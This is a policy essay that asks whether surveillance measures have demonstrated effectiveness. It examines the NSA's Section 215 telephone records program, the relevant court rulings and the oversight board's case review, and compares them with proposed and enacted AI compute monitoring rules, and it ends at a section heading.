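# Demonstrated effectiveness as a condition of necessity: from NSA telephone metadata to compute monitoring

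## The telephone records program and the idea of monitoring compute

When a government monitors people or companies in the name of security, critics usually ask whether the monitoring is necessary. Courts, legislatures and oversight bodies take necessity to include several requirements. One is demonstrated effectiveness, meaning evidence that the measure turns up plots, smugglers or forbidden projects that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Officials often explain only how the measure could work if things went as planned, which does not show that it does work.

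From 2006 to 2015, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the government, collected the records of nearly all American telephone calls under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act. A federal oversight board examined this Section 215 program in 2014 and found that it had made no concrete difference in any counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Compute monitoring, by contrast, is mostly still a plan. Several governments and many researchers want authorities to know who holds the computing power behind advanced AI, where it is, and what large jobs it runs. A few parts of this plan are already law, but most have no track record to examine.

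### What the NSA collected and how analysts searched it

The collection began in late 2001, after the September 11 attacks, on the President's authority alone. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court) first approved the program under Section 215 in May 2006, according to *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), the oversight board chairman's testimony to Congress. The court sits in secret and at the time normally heard only the government's side. Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation, and the government asked the court to renew the order about every ninety days. Until August 2013, no judge had written an opinion explaining why the statute allowed the program.

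Under each order, certain telephone companies sent the NSA their new call records every day. A record gave the two numbers, the date and time, and the length of the call. Most of the calls were purely domestic, local ones included. All of this was metadata, meaning data about a communication and not its content: the NSA received no conversations and no subscriber names under the program, and the companies stripped out the data showing which cell tower a phone had used. (Putting a name to a number is not hard, of course, and the government had other means of doing it.)

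Analysts could search the database only from a "seed", usually a telephone number, and only after one of twenty-two designated NSA officials had found a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the seed was associated with terrorism. The software then returned every number that had been in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second hop), and every number in contact with that second group (the third hop).

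Suppose a search starts from one suspect's number, and every number has 75 contacts that have not yet appeared in the chain. The first hop gives 75 numbers, the second 75 × 75 = 5,625, and the third about 420,000. The NSA used just under 300 seeds in 2012. On the same assumption, and ignoring overlap between the chains, three-hop searches from all of that year's seeds would reach more than 120 million numbers.

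In a sense, that figure stopped being hypothetical in late 2012, when the FISA court approved an automated process that periodically ran every approved seed and put everything within three hops into a separate repository, the "corporate store". Analysts could search the store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, using terms that nobody had vetted for a link to terrorism. The NSA had to delete ordinary records after five years, but it could keep whatever a query had returned for longer. Nobody ever looked at the great majority of the records.

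The program produced leads, mainly for the FBI. Between May 2006 and May 2009, the NSA sent other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 telephone numbers or similar identifiers. These counts do not show whether the reports affected any investigation.

The public learned of the program on June 5, 2013, when *The Guardian* published an article based on classified documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. A week later thirteen senators asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (the Board) to investigate, and President Obama soon added his own request.

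The Board is an independent, bipartisan agency inside the executive branch. The commission on the September 11 attacks recommended it, and Congress put it into its present form in 2007. It has a full-time chairman and four part-time members, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms for staggered six-year terms. Medine, its first chairman in that form, had taken office only days before the *Guardian* article, and the Board was barely running. By statute it reviews what the executive branch does against terrorism and checks that the need for it "is balanced with the need to protect privacy and civil liberties". It can recommend that a program end but cannot order it. For this review, its members had access that few outside reviewers of surveillance programs have had. They received classified briefings and internal documents and watched a demonstration at the NSA. They also held two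 public forums before they reported in January 2014.

### Compute, and why anyone would monitor it

"Compute" is the AI field's word for the processing power used to train or run a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Developers estimate the total for a training run with a rule of thumb, multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text, and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

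Analysts can calculate the same quantity from the hardware. AI chips do many of these operations in parallel, and Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard of comparison. It peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training, and a real training run might get 40% of that. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take roughly 29,000 H100s a hundred days. Because newer chips do more operations per second, analysts convert fleets of mixed hardware into H100-equivalents.

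Legislators have written some of these numbers into law as training-compute thresholds, the amounts above which a legal duty applies. Training compute is a crude proxy, since it does not determine what a model can do or how dangerous it is. But a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

The case for monitoring compute rather than the other ingredients of AI starts from this measurability. Training data and algorithms can be copied in seconds and leave little trace, whereas chips are physical objects that can be counted, and a cluster of 29,000 H100s draws roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as thirty thousand American homes. Supply is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands,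 can make. An authority tracing chips could therefore start with a short list of companies. The largest training runs have so far needed very large numbers of chips, so a developer at the frontier cannot easily do without them.

All of that shows that compute is convenient to monitor. But the NSA's program was also feasible, and feasibility doesn't show that monitoring is effective.

### Four forms of compute monitoring and their status in December 2026

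The United States was the first to try making developers report large training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required companies to tell the government when they were training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to describe how they protected the model and report the results of their safety tests. Anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

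The closest rule now in force is in the EU's AI Act, under which a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, and then assess and reduce the model's risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. The largest version of Llama 3.1 would be well above the EU threshold but well below the American one.

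US states have used the higher figure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The larger developers must publish a safety framework, and all of them must report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective January 1, 2027, is similar. Both laws use compute to determine which developers they cover, but neither requires a report of each large training run, as the 2023 order did, so they are compute monitoring only in a limited sense.

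**Reports by cloud providers.** Much of the world's AI compute is rented, and the company that owns the chips may know little about what a customer does with them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, proposed a rule to address this. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when one trained a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The identity checks come from a January 2021 executive order. The reporting requirement came from the 2023 order, so it has lost its legal basis. Comments closed on April 29, 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, still listed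 the consultation as under processing two years later. There is no sign of a final rule or a formal withdrawal.

Washington has since approached rented compute through export controls instead. A rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, requires licence applicants to list remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and calls for the recipient of the chips to screen its customers. In the same month, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access itself. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, cloud companies had worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export. The bill still needs Senate approval and the President's signature.

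BIS then acted without waiting for Congress. BIS (2026) says its rule, in effect since November 19, 2026, is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the scale BIS uses to rate chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the cutoff is about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would need about a year to reach even the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

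This requires a licence but does not give cloud companies a general duty to report on their customers. But an operator can hardly tell whether it needs a licence without finding out who its customers' parent companies are and how much compute they use. Much of the monitoring would therefore happen inside private firms, and the government would see the part included in licence applications.

**Chip tracking** aims to establish where chips end up after sale, using paperwork, audits, or a signal that the chip itself sends. Export licensing already gives the US government some of this information on paper. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department later drafted and then withdrew another rule that would have required US approval for chip exports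 to anywhere in the world, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule but added licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, on the ground that chips leak through them.

No general US requirement to verify a chip's location is in force yet. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which was under consideration for the Senate's annual defense bill in mid-November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

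**Inspection under an international agreement.** In this version, states would declare their large data centers to one another or to a common body, and inspectors would check that the declared chips were there and perhaps what they had been running. The usual model is nuclear safeguards. No such agreement exists, but some arguments about design bear directly on whether inspection would work. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the "periodic" audits in that bill need not be random or at short notice, as nuclear inspections are, which gives the inspected party time to prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection does not depend on any. With time to prepare, the inspected party could hide violations, and even a fully established inspection regime could find very little.

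### What would have to be shown

Commenters on the proposed cloud rule have already demanded evidence that it would work. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud and hosting companies, told the Commerce Department that there was "zero substantial evidence in the record" that the rule would improve security. It said the record lacked data on which cloud services attackers use and for what, how much harm results, and how much of that harm identity checks would prevent. It also quoted a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which had concluded in 2023 that such checks "would be unlikely to decrease" the abuse. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that had entered American networks through valid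 accounts. ITIF thought it unclear whether the rule would stop an actor like that.

These critics are not neutral, since the coalition's members would have to pay for the checks and the advisory committee's members come from the telecommunications and technology industries. Their evidence is also about hackers renting servers, so it does little to show whether a provider would notice a foreign customer training a very large model. Such training takes thousands of chips for weeks and is much harder to mistake for ordinary business.

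Still, the department's position raised a problem that will recur. A rule that has never operated has no results, so a strict demand for results would block every new measure, including good ones. But if a plausible account is enough, the telephone records program would have passed in 2006. It then ran for seven years before anyone outside the government could ask what it had found. What does a government have to show, and when, before it can call such a measure necessary?

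## What "necessary" requires: three strengths of the effectiveness test

Officials and their critics often mean different things when they argue about whether a surveillance measure "works", because the word covers three claims. The weakest, which lawyers call suitability, is that the measure could help, and it requires only a plausible way for the measure to serve its aim. Demonstrated effectiveness requires evidence that the measure does help, and roughly how much. Unique value is the hardest to show, because the authorities must have got results they would not have got with less intrusive tools.

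Suppose a program contributes to ten investigations a year, but targeted court orders would have turned up the same information in nine of them. The program's unique value is then one investigation a year. An auditor can count the ten from case files, but to identify the one, the auditor has to reconstruct what investigators would have done without the program, which nobody records.

Courts that apply a necessity test usually ask whether a measure advances its aim and whether anything less intrusive would do as well. A measure that achieves nothing can't be necessary even under the second question alone, because doing nothing would be less intrusive and achieve just as much. The legal disagreement is over who must prove that a measure is useful and how strong the proof must be.

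### Human rights standards

After the Snowden disclosures, the UN General Assembly asked the UN's human rights office (OHCHR) to report on surveillance and privacy. The main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy but does not spell out when a state may interfere. OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014) filled that gap using court rulings and earlier comments by the committee that oversees the treaty. It put the burden of proof on the state and took the view that collecting communications data interferes with privacy even if no one looks at the records.

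OHCHR used two standards of effectiveness within two paragraphs. A state must show that a restriction has "some chance of achieving that goal", which is the weakest form of the suitability test. But it must also weigh the interference against "the actual benefit it yields", and a benefit is actual only once it has occurred. The two standards are consistent if "some chance" is the test for starting a program and "actual benefit" is the test for continuing one, although OHCHR did not put it that way.

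The office also wanted states to choose the least intrusive measure that might achieve the result. It warned that finding a few needles does not by itself justify searching the haystack, since the effect on the haystack also matters. It concluded that laws requiring phone and internet companies to store everyone's metadata appear neither necessary nor proportionate. It reached that conclusion without discussing what the stored data had achieved.

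The European Convention on Human Rights lets public authorities interfere with private life only where this is "necessary in a democratic society" for aims such as national security. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights explained that "necessary" is weaker than "indispensable" but stronger than "useful" or "desirable". The interference must answer a "pressing social need". Much of that test concerns how serious the problem is, which does not show that a given measure relieves it.

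The court is stricter about secret surveillance. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016) it required such surveillance to be strictly necessary for obtaining vital intelligence in an individual operation, which comes close to asking for unique value case by case. Bulk collection fits that formula badly, because when the authorities collect the data there is usually no individual operation yet. (In 2021 the court nevertheless accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk if they apply safeguards from start to finish.)

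The most demanding standard on paper comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority that advises the EU's institutions on privacy. Its *Assessing the necessity of measures that limit the fundamental right* (2017) is a non-binding checklist for officials who draft new laws. The fourth step distinguishes an "appropriate" measure from an effective one. An appropriate measure has a logical link to its aim and need not address every aspect of the problem. Beyond appropriateness, drafters must show that existing measures fall short, that less intrusive ones would too, and that the new measure would do better. The EDPS wants all of this supported by facts or statistics "capable of scientific verification" before the law passes. At this stage, saving money does not justify choosing the more intrusive option.

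The checklist conflates two claims when it explains "genuinely effective" as "essential", because a measure can work well without being essential.

The EDPS had already applied this approach to a 2011 proposal to screen air passengers' booking data for terrorists and serious criminals. The European Commission had supported the proposal by citing a rate of 14,000 offences per 100,000 people. The EDPS objected that this rate included all crime, while the system would target only a narrow part of it. In 2015 it added that recent events in the EU had exposed intelligence gaps unrelated to air travel, and that closer attention to known suspects might in some cases work better than profiling millions of travelers. The EU still adopted the system in 2016.

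### Evasion and error before the EU's highest court

That system came before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which had already ruled on a comparable measure. In both cases the judges had to decide whether a mass data measure was "appropriate" even though it clearly missed some people or flagged the wrong ones.

The earlier ruling, the CJEU's *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), concerned a 2006 directive that made phone and internet companies keep metadata on practically the whole European population for between six months and two years. The companies held the records and the authorities requested them, so the arrangement was less centralized than the Section 215 program, but it covered more kinds of data. Two of the Austrian challengers and the Portuguese government pointed out that some means of communication fell outside the directive or allowed anonymity. The court agreed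 that this limited what retention could achieve, but held that it did not make retention inappropriate, because the data still gave prosecutors "additional opportunities to shed light on serious crime". On this point the court cited no figures for the crimes the data had helped solve or the share of communications that escaped retention.

The CJEU still struck down the directive because it had hardly any limits. It required no link between a threat and the people whose data companies kept, no independent check before the authorities got access, and no objective basis for the length of storage. Better results would not have fixed these defects. The court held that even the fight against terrorism does not in itself make such a measure necessary.

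Eight years later, in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU had some data on performance. Under the passenger directive, airlines send booking records to a national unit, which automatically compares them with databases and risk criteria. A Commission review had found that, after human checks, at least five out of six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 were wrong matches. The court accepted that such a high rate of false alarms, together with the offenders the software might miss, could limit the system's appropriateness. It still found the system appropriate, partly because the software had already identified some passengers who posed a risk and partly because staff must review every match before the police act on it.

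So this time the judges did look at results, but some successes were enough for them, and they did not require a particular success rate. The one match in six that survives review only identifies a passenger worth a closer look, which is much less than foiling an attack.

In Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula object that the court never said how many false alarms would be too many and that it ignored the base rate problem, which arises whenever someone searches a huge population for something very rare. Suppose that 100 million passengers include 1,000 dangerous ones, and that software catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of everyone else. It flags 900 people correctly and about 100,000 by mistake, so more than 99% of its alarms are false. Human reviewers can clear the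 innocent, but they have to do roughly a hundred reviews for each dangerous person flagged.

In 2022 the CJEU considered evasion again, this time as a reason for broad screening. It allowed authorities to screen every passenger entering or leaving the EU, because offenders could use an exemption for certain groups or places of origin to avoid the checks. Together with the 2014 ruling, this makes evasion a weak argument for challengers, since gaps in a measure do not defeat it and the risk of gaps can justify widening it. The court was stricter about flights inside the EU. A member state may screen all of those only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable, and otherwise must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports.

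"Appropriate" is therefore a low bar in EU law, and the harder questions arise when a court compares alternatives. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), another data retention case, the Advocate General, who advises the court, urged national judges to look beyond "mere utility" and check that no other measure, or combination of measures, would be as effective. In practice, much depends on who has to produce the alternative. The EDPS notes that the court upheld fingerprints in passports after finding that nobody had told it of a less intrusive method that worked well enough. If the government had carried the burden of proof, it would have had to rule out such methods itself.

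### American courts and low yields

American constitutional law does not generally require a search to be necessary. The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable" searches and seizures, and when police stop drivers without suspicion, judges weigh the public interest, and how much the stops advance it, against the intrusion. Effectiveness is therefore one factor, and a minor one, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990) shows.

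Michigan had run one sobriety checkpoint for 75 minutes. It delayed 126 vehicles by about 25 seconds each and led to two arrests for drunk driving, a yield of 1.6%. After extensive testimony, the state courts found that such checkpoints were generally ineffective and ruled against them. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, noting that in 1976 it had accepted a yield of about 0.5% at a checkpoint for detecting illegal immigrants. More importantly, it held that politically accountable officials, not judges, should choose "among reasonable alternative law enforcement techniques."

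Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that nothing showed the same officers would have made fewer arrests on ordinary patrol. The majority declined to ask this unique value question, but it did want some evidence. It distinguished an earlier case in which police had stopped cars at random and the state had no data to suggest that the stops would make roads safer.

A higher yield doesn't guarantee success in court either. About 9% of stops at drug checkpoints in Indianapolis ended in an arrest, according to the ruling reprinted in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*. Just over half of the arrests were for drug crimes. The Supreme Court struck those checkpoints down in 2000 because their main purpose was ordinary crime control.

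Two district judges ruled on the Section 215 program in December 2013, eleven days apart, and reached opposite conclusions. In *Klayman v. Obama* (2013), Judge Richard Leon in Washington found that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing a violation of the Fourth Amendment. The government had argued that the database let it identify unknown suspects faster than other methods could. Leon looked for a case in which that speed had mattered, but saw no apparent urgency in any of the government's three examples. He also noted that the government could have asked to show him classified evidence in private but had chosen not to. He had "serious doubts" about the program's value in urgent investigations.

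Judge William Pauley in New York considered largely the same examples in *ACLU v. Clapper* and wrote that the program's effectiveness "cannot be seriously disputed". His ruling did not depend on this, because he concluded that the program involved no search and so did not have to weigh its effectiveness against its intrusion on privacy. He relied on a 1979 Supreme Court holding that people have no protected privacy interest in the numbers they dial. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued that the government could get the same information by less intrusive means, but Pauley answered that the Fourth Amendment does not require the least intrusive search.

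Leon and Pauley disagreed partly about what the government had to prove. Leon wanted to know whether the database had achieved something that other methods would have achieved too late, while Pauley was satisfied that it had contributed to investigations. Three examples can show that the database contributed without showing that other methods would have been too slow.

Higher courts never resolved this, because they decided both appeals on grounds other than efficacy. An appeals court vacated the Washington ruling in 2015, according to Georgetown Law's collection of surveillance cases. The plaintiffs were customers of Verizon Wireless, but the leaked court order named a sister company, and the judges held that the plaintiffs had not established standing for an injunction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Does the Latest Court Ruling on NSA Telephone Metadata Program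 Mean?* Another appeals court overturned Pauley's decision that year on the wording of the statute.

### Does proof have to come first?

Critics of surveillance often go further than any of these courts and say that a government must prove its case before it starts. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An intrusion on people's rights needs a justification.
2. Only the intrusion's benefits can justify it.
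3. Benefits that nobody has shown do not count.
4. So the government must prove the benefits before it intrudes.

Hardly anyone denies that intrusions need justifying, but people disagree about what counts as an intrusion. Pauley held that collecting dialed numbers was not a search, so the question of justification did not arise under the Constitution. OHCHR holds that even the possibility of information being captured interferes with privacy. Its position is more convincing for a database that lets an analyst trace anyone's contacts, because a person is exposed as soon as their record is added, even if nobody reads it.

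The claim that only benefits can justify an intrusion also holds up fairly well. A clear statute, a court order and strict access rules can make an intrusion lawful and less harmful, but they are not reasons to have it. The EDPS's guidelines on video cameras rejected systems that "merely provide the illusion of greater security", and few ministers would want to openly defend a program on the ground that it reassures the public. Benefits include deterrence and insurance against rare disasters, which a count of foiled plots can miss. But benefits alone are never enough, as the fate of the data retention directive shows.

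The main problem is the idea that unproven benefits do not count, which is a bad rule for making decisions if taken literally. A measure with a one in ten chance of preventing a serious attack has some value before anyone knows whether it will work, and giving it no weight treats missing evidence as evidence of failure. A more defensible version would count a benefit in proportion to the evidence for it and demand more evidence as the intrusion grows. Courts already do something like this. The CJEU reviewed data retention strictly because the interference was so serious, while the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a 25-second delay leniently.

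Another objection is that judges may be unable to assess the evidence. They know little about policing and less about intelligence, and voters cannot remove them for getting it wrong, at least in the federal courts. This is a serious objection to a test of unique value, which would have a judge second-guess how a police chief deploys patrols. It is a much weaker objection to requiring some evidence of results, because courts regularly weigh expert testimony on unfamiliar subjects.

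The reason for deference in Michigan also doesn't apply well to the Section 215 program. Michigan's officials were politically accountable for a program that drivers could see at the roadside, but voters could not hold anyone accountable for the NSA's program while it was secret.

Secrecy is the harder problem. Pauley warned that each success the government describes in public can also teach its enemies how it gathers intelligence. That is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a judge can review it in private, as Leon was willing to do. In private review, however, the government picks the examples and nobody argues the other side. OHCHR found that in several countries judicial review of digital surveillance had amounted to rubber-stamping, and it favored adding parliamentary scrutiny and an independent oversight body. An oversight body with security clearances and time to go through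 the files can check a program's effectiveness more thoroughly than a district judge who has three examples. The Board was about to try this with the telephone records. If courts are badly placed to judge effectiveness, it makes more sense to give the job to a better-placed body than to leave it undone.

Comparing the harm from the two possible mistakes cannot help anyone decide which security programs to keep. A cautious official might argue that ending a program that works could lead to deaths, while keeping a useless one does a little harm to a great many people, but the same argument can be made for any security program, however useless.

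In any case, the conclusion is too demanding if "proof" means results, because a measure that is only proposed, as the cloud rule was, cannot have produced any. A government can have the kind of evidence on the EDPS checklist in advance, about the size of the problem, the failings of existing measures and the probable failings of less intrusive ones. This evidence can be enough to justify starting a measure, more easily where the intrusion is slight. It is a poor reason for continuing one after several years in which the government could have checked whether its prediction came true.

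## How the Board tested the telephone records program

Judges Leon and Pauley had each worked from a few examples in the government's court filings, but the Board could read the files behind those examples. In the summer of 2013, after the Snowden disclosures, the intelligence agencies listed 54 counterterrorism events in which either of two surveillance programs had "contributed to a success story". One was the Section 215 telephone records program, and the other was the Section 702 program, which collects the content of emails and calls when the target is a foreigner abroad. Only twelve of the 54 events involved the telephone records. Not all 54 were plots. *How to Evaluate Whether the NSA's Telephony Metadata Program Makes Us Safer*, an article on the national security law site Just Security, notes that they included a prosecution for funding a terrorist group.

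The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) examines what the phone records added to each of the twelve cases, and whether a targeted request for one suspect's records would have produced the same result. The Board asked the agencies follow-up questions and sent them drafts of parts of its effectiveness analysis, without the conclusions, so that they could correct errors and fill gaps. These steps make it harder to argue that the Board overlooked something important.

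The government chose the twelve cases, and its selection presumably favored the program, because an agency defending a program under political attack will put forward its best examples. If even these cases showed little, the rest probably showed less. However, the agencies compiled the list after the fact, so they could have missed something.

### The standard and the alternatives

The Board conceded that the program is difficult to test fairly. The NSA combines phone records with wiretaps, informants and other sources, and a search yields only leads, which the FBI has to follow up. A tool can also make the country safer without supplying the decisive clue. The Board therefore did not require the program to have foiled an attack by itself.

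But the Board also held that a tool with serious effects on privacy "cannot be regarded as justified merely because it provides some value". It wanted to know, particularly for a program that reached nearly every American, whether less intrusive means could achieve comparable results and whether any unique value outweighed the harm to privacy and civil liberties. This test of unique value was stricter than the tests most courts had applied when ruling on surveillance and searches.

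The less intrusive means were the ordinary ways of getting phone records. The FBI can use a grand jury subpoena or a national security letter, a written demand it can send to a company without a judge's approval. Either way, the government must name the numbers it is asking about and have some reason to connect them to an investigation.

The NSA's database had three advantages over these tools. A search took moments once an official had approved the seed, while a letter or subpoena could take days or longer. The database went back five years, whereas federal rules required phone companies to keep call records for only eighteen months. It also showed the contacts of contacts automatically. Suppose suspect A calls B, and nothing about the calls looks unusual, so an agent who has only A's records has no reason to request B's. B may also be in touch with C, whose number is of great interest to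 the agency, and a two-hop search would reveal the link between A and C.

In practice the gap was narrower. According to press accounts that the Board cited, AT&T employees worked in drug enforcement offices and answered subpoenas using records going back to 1987. Phone company staff worked inside an FBI unit under a similar arrangement from 2003 to 2008. At least one company could return records two hops out in response to a single request, though only from its own records.

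Targeted collection also has a limit that faster paperwork can't remove. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that it provides data on what a target does after collection begins, but not on past activities. This objection is strong where nobody else has kept the records, but weaker for American phone calls, because the phone companies had to keep their records for at least eighteen months anyway.

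The Board claimed that targeted requests are less intrusive than the database, but it did not study how the government uses national security letters, and it acknowledged that these letters raise privacy concerns of their own. Its claim therefore depends on scale. A letter exposes the contacts of one suspect, while the database held the calls of people whom nobody suspected of anything.

### Seven kinds of value

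The Board sorted the twelve cases by what the phone records had contributed, using seven categories of its own.

| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ruled out a US link to a foreign suspect or plot | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped investigators set priorities in an urgent case | 4 |
| Identified an unknown suspect | 1 (arguably) |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
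| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Contributed directly to disrupting a plot | 0 |

The counts add up to 17 because one case can belong to several categories. For example, the phone records could confirm details about a known suspect during an urgent investigation. The Board did not claim that its categories were scientifically precise. Another reviewer might classify the cases differently, but that would not add any cases to the categories that had none.

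The government had defended the program mainly as a way to find terrorist operatives and networks, particularly inside the United States. The last four rows of the table cover this purpose and contain one doubtful case. In the four urgent cases, the NSA got numbers to the FBI quickly, but the information did not help stop an attack.

In seven of the twelve cases, the NSA gave the FBI leads for an investigation. In five of these, the FBI had obtained the same information by other means, so the Board could tell what would have happened without the database.

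One of the five cases was Operation Wi-Fi, which concerned a very early plan to bomb the New York Stock Exchange. While monitoring an extremist in Yemen online, the NSA noticed a contact in Kansas City, and the FBI identified him and found the others involved. The NSA searched the phone records only after that, and the search gave the FBI numbers that it also found on its own. Investigators also identified David Coleman Headley, a Chicago man who helped organize the 2008 Mumbai attacks, without the database, and the phone records only corroborated what the FBI obtained elsewhere. The Board did not name the other three cases but described the same pattern.

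Just Security objects that critics dismiss this kind of duplication too easily, since corroboration helps people make decisions and backup systems are often sensible. Corroboration helps when the second source is independent. But if the FBI and the NSA both got a suspect's call records from the same phone company, a match shows little more than that both copies are accurate. A backup can be useful when the main system fails, but the Board found no case in which that had happened.

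### The New York subway plot

The database did supply new information in the two remaining investigations. The better known of these concerned the 2009 plot to bomb the New York City subway, which officials often cited when defending the NSA.

On September 6 and 7, 2009, the NSA intercepted emails from an unknown person in the United States to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan whom it was already monitoring. The sender wanted advice about explosives, and the urgent tone suggested that an attack was close. The FBI used a national security letter to identify the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and put his home under 24-hour surveillance. FBI agents followed him on September 9 when he set off by car for New York, where he planned to meet associates, finish the bombs and detonate them on Manhattan subway lines.

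Zazi then found out that he was being investigated. When he reached New York on September 10, police stopped him on the George Washington Bridge for what they told him was a random drug search. Around the same time, agents showed his photograph to an imam and asked about him, and the imam told Zazi about their questions. Zazi flew home on September 12. He later said that he and his associates had abandoned the plan because they knew the government was watching. Agents searched three apartments in Queens on September 14, found bomb components, and arrested Zazi five days later.

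Monitoring a known courier's email exposed the plot, and an accidental tip-off ended it. The NSA sent the FBI an early report on calls from Zazi's phone and more leads later, but these did not direct agents to his associates in New York or to the apartments. The Board found one concrete result, a previously unknown phone number belonging to Adis Medunjanin, one of the conspirators, but the FBI already knew about him and his connection to Zazi.

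The Board saw no indication that the FBI needed the database to get Medunjanin's number, and the dates support this. He was under suspicion from the start, but the FBI did not arrest him until January 2010. Agents knew his name and had four months to ask the phone companies for the number, so the speed of the NSA's search made little difference. The Board also found no sign that keeping five years of records or tracing contacts over several hops had helped.

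### The Moalin case

Basaaly Moalin's case was the only one in which the Board thought the phone records had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect. In 2007 the NSA was tracking a phone number in Somalia that it associated with the terrorist group al-Shabaab. It told the FBI that this number was indirectly connected to an unknown number in San Diego. The FBI saw that the San Diego number was already linked to pending investigations and opened a preliminary inquiry.

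Agents used a national security letter and database checks to trace the number to Moalin. The FBI had investigated him several years earlier and closed the case for lack of information. It reopened the case and found that he and three other men were sending money to al-Shabaab. A jury convicted all four in 2013.

The Board accepted that the NSA's report prompted the investigation, though the crime was sending money rather than planning an attack. It doubted that the program had been necessary, because the number was a common link among pending FBI cases and agents might well have noticed it anyway. The NSA had also started from one specific foreign number, which investigators could have traced with targeted requests.

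The Board's argument about alternatives is weakest here. A search of contacts' contacts is designed to find indirect links, and the Board admitted that conventional techniques might have been slower or less likely to find this one. "May well have discovered" is a guess about what agents would have done, whereas in the five duplicate cases the Board could point to information the FBI had actually obtained. A fair reading would tentatively credit the program with one investigation in seven years.

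Speed does not seem to have mattered in this case either. *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (2014), by Cahall, Bergen and colleagues at the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, cites court records showing that the FBI began wiretapping Moalin's phone about two months after the NSA's tip. That left ample time for a targeted request.

The Moalin case became even weaker evidence for the program on appeal. In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit reviewed the classified surveillance applications and held that the government may have violated the Fourth Amendment by collecting the metadata, but that the collection had not tainted the trial evidence. The court found that the metadata did not supply the probable cause for the wiretap warrant and was not necessary for it. Officials had publicly presented the case as a success for the program, and the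 court wrote that any contrary impression their statements may have created was inconsistent with the classified record.

The ruling does not directly contradict the Board. A tip can prompt agents to open a file without playing any part in the later warrant application, and the court was deciding only whether the evidence was admissible. Still, the ruling gives reason for caution about public success stories. The government had an incentive to stress the metadata's contribution in Congress and to minimize it in the appeal. Judges with access to the classified record found that it did not support the stronger account.

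### Cases with nothing to find

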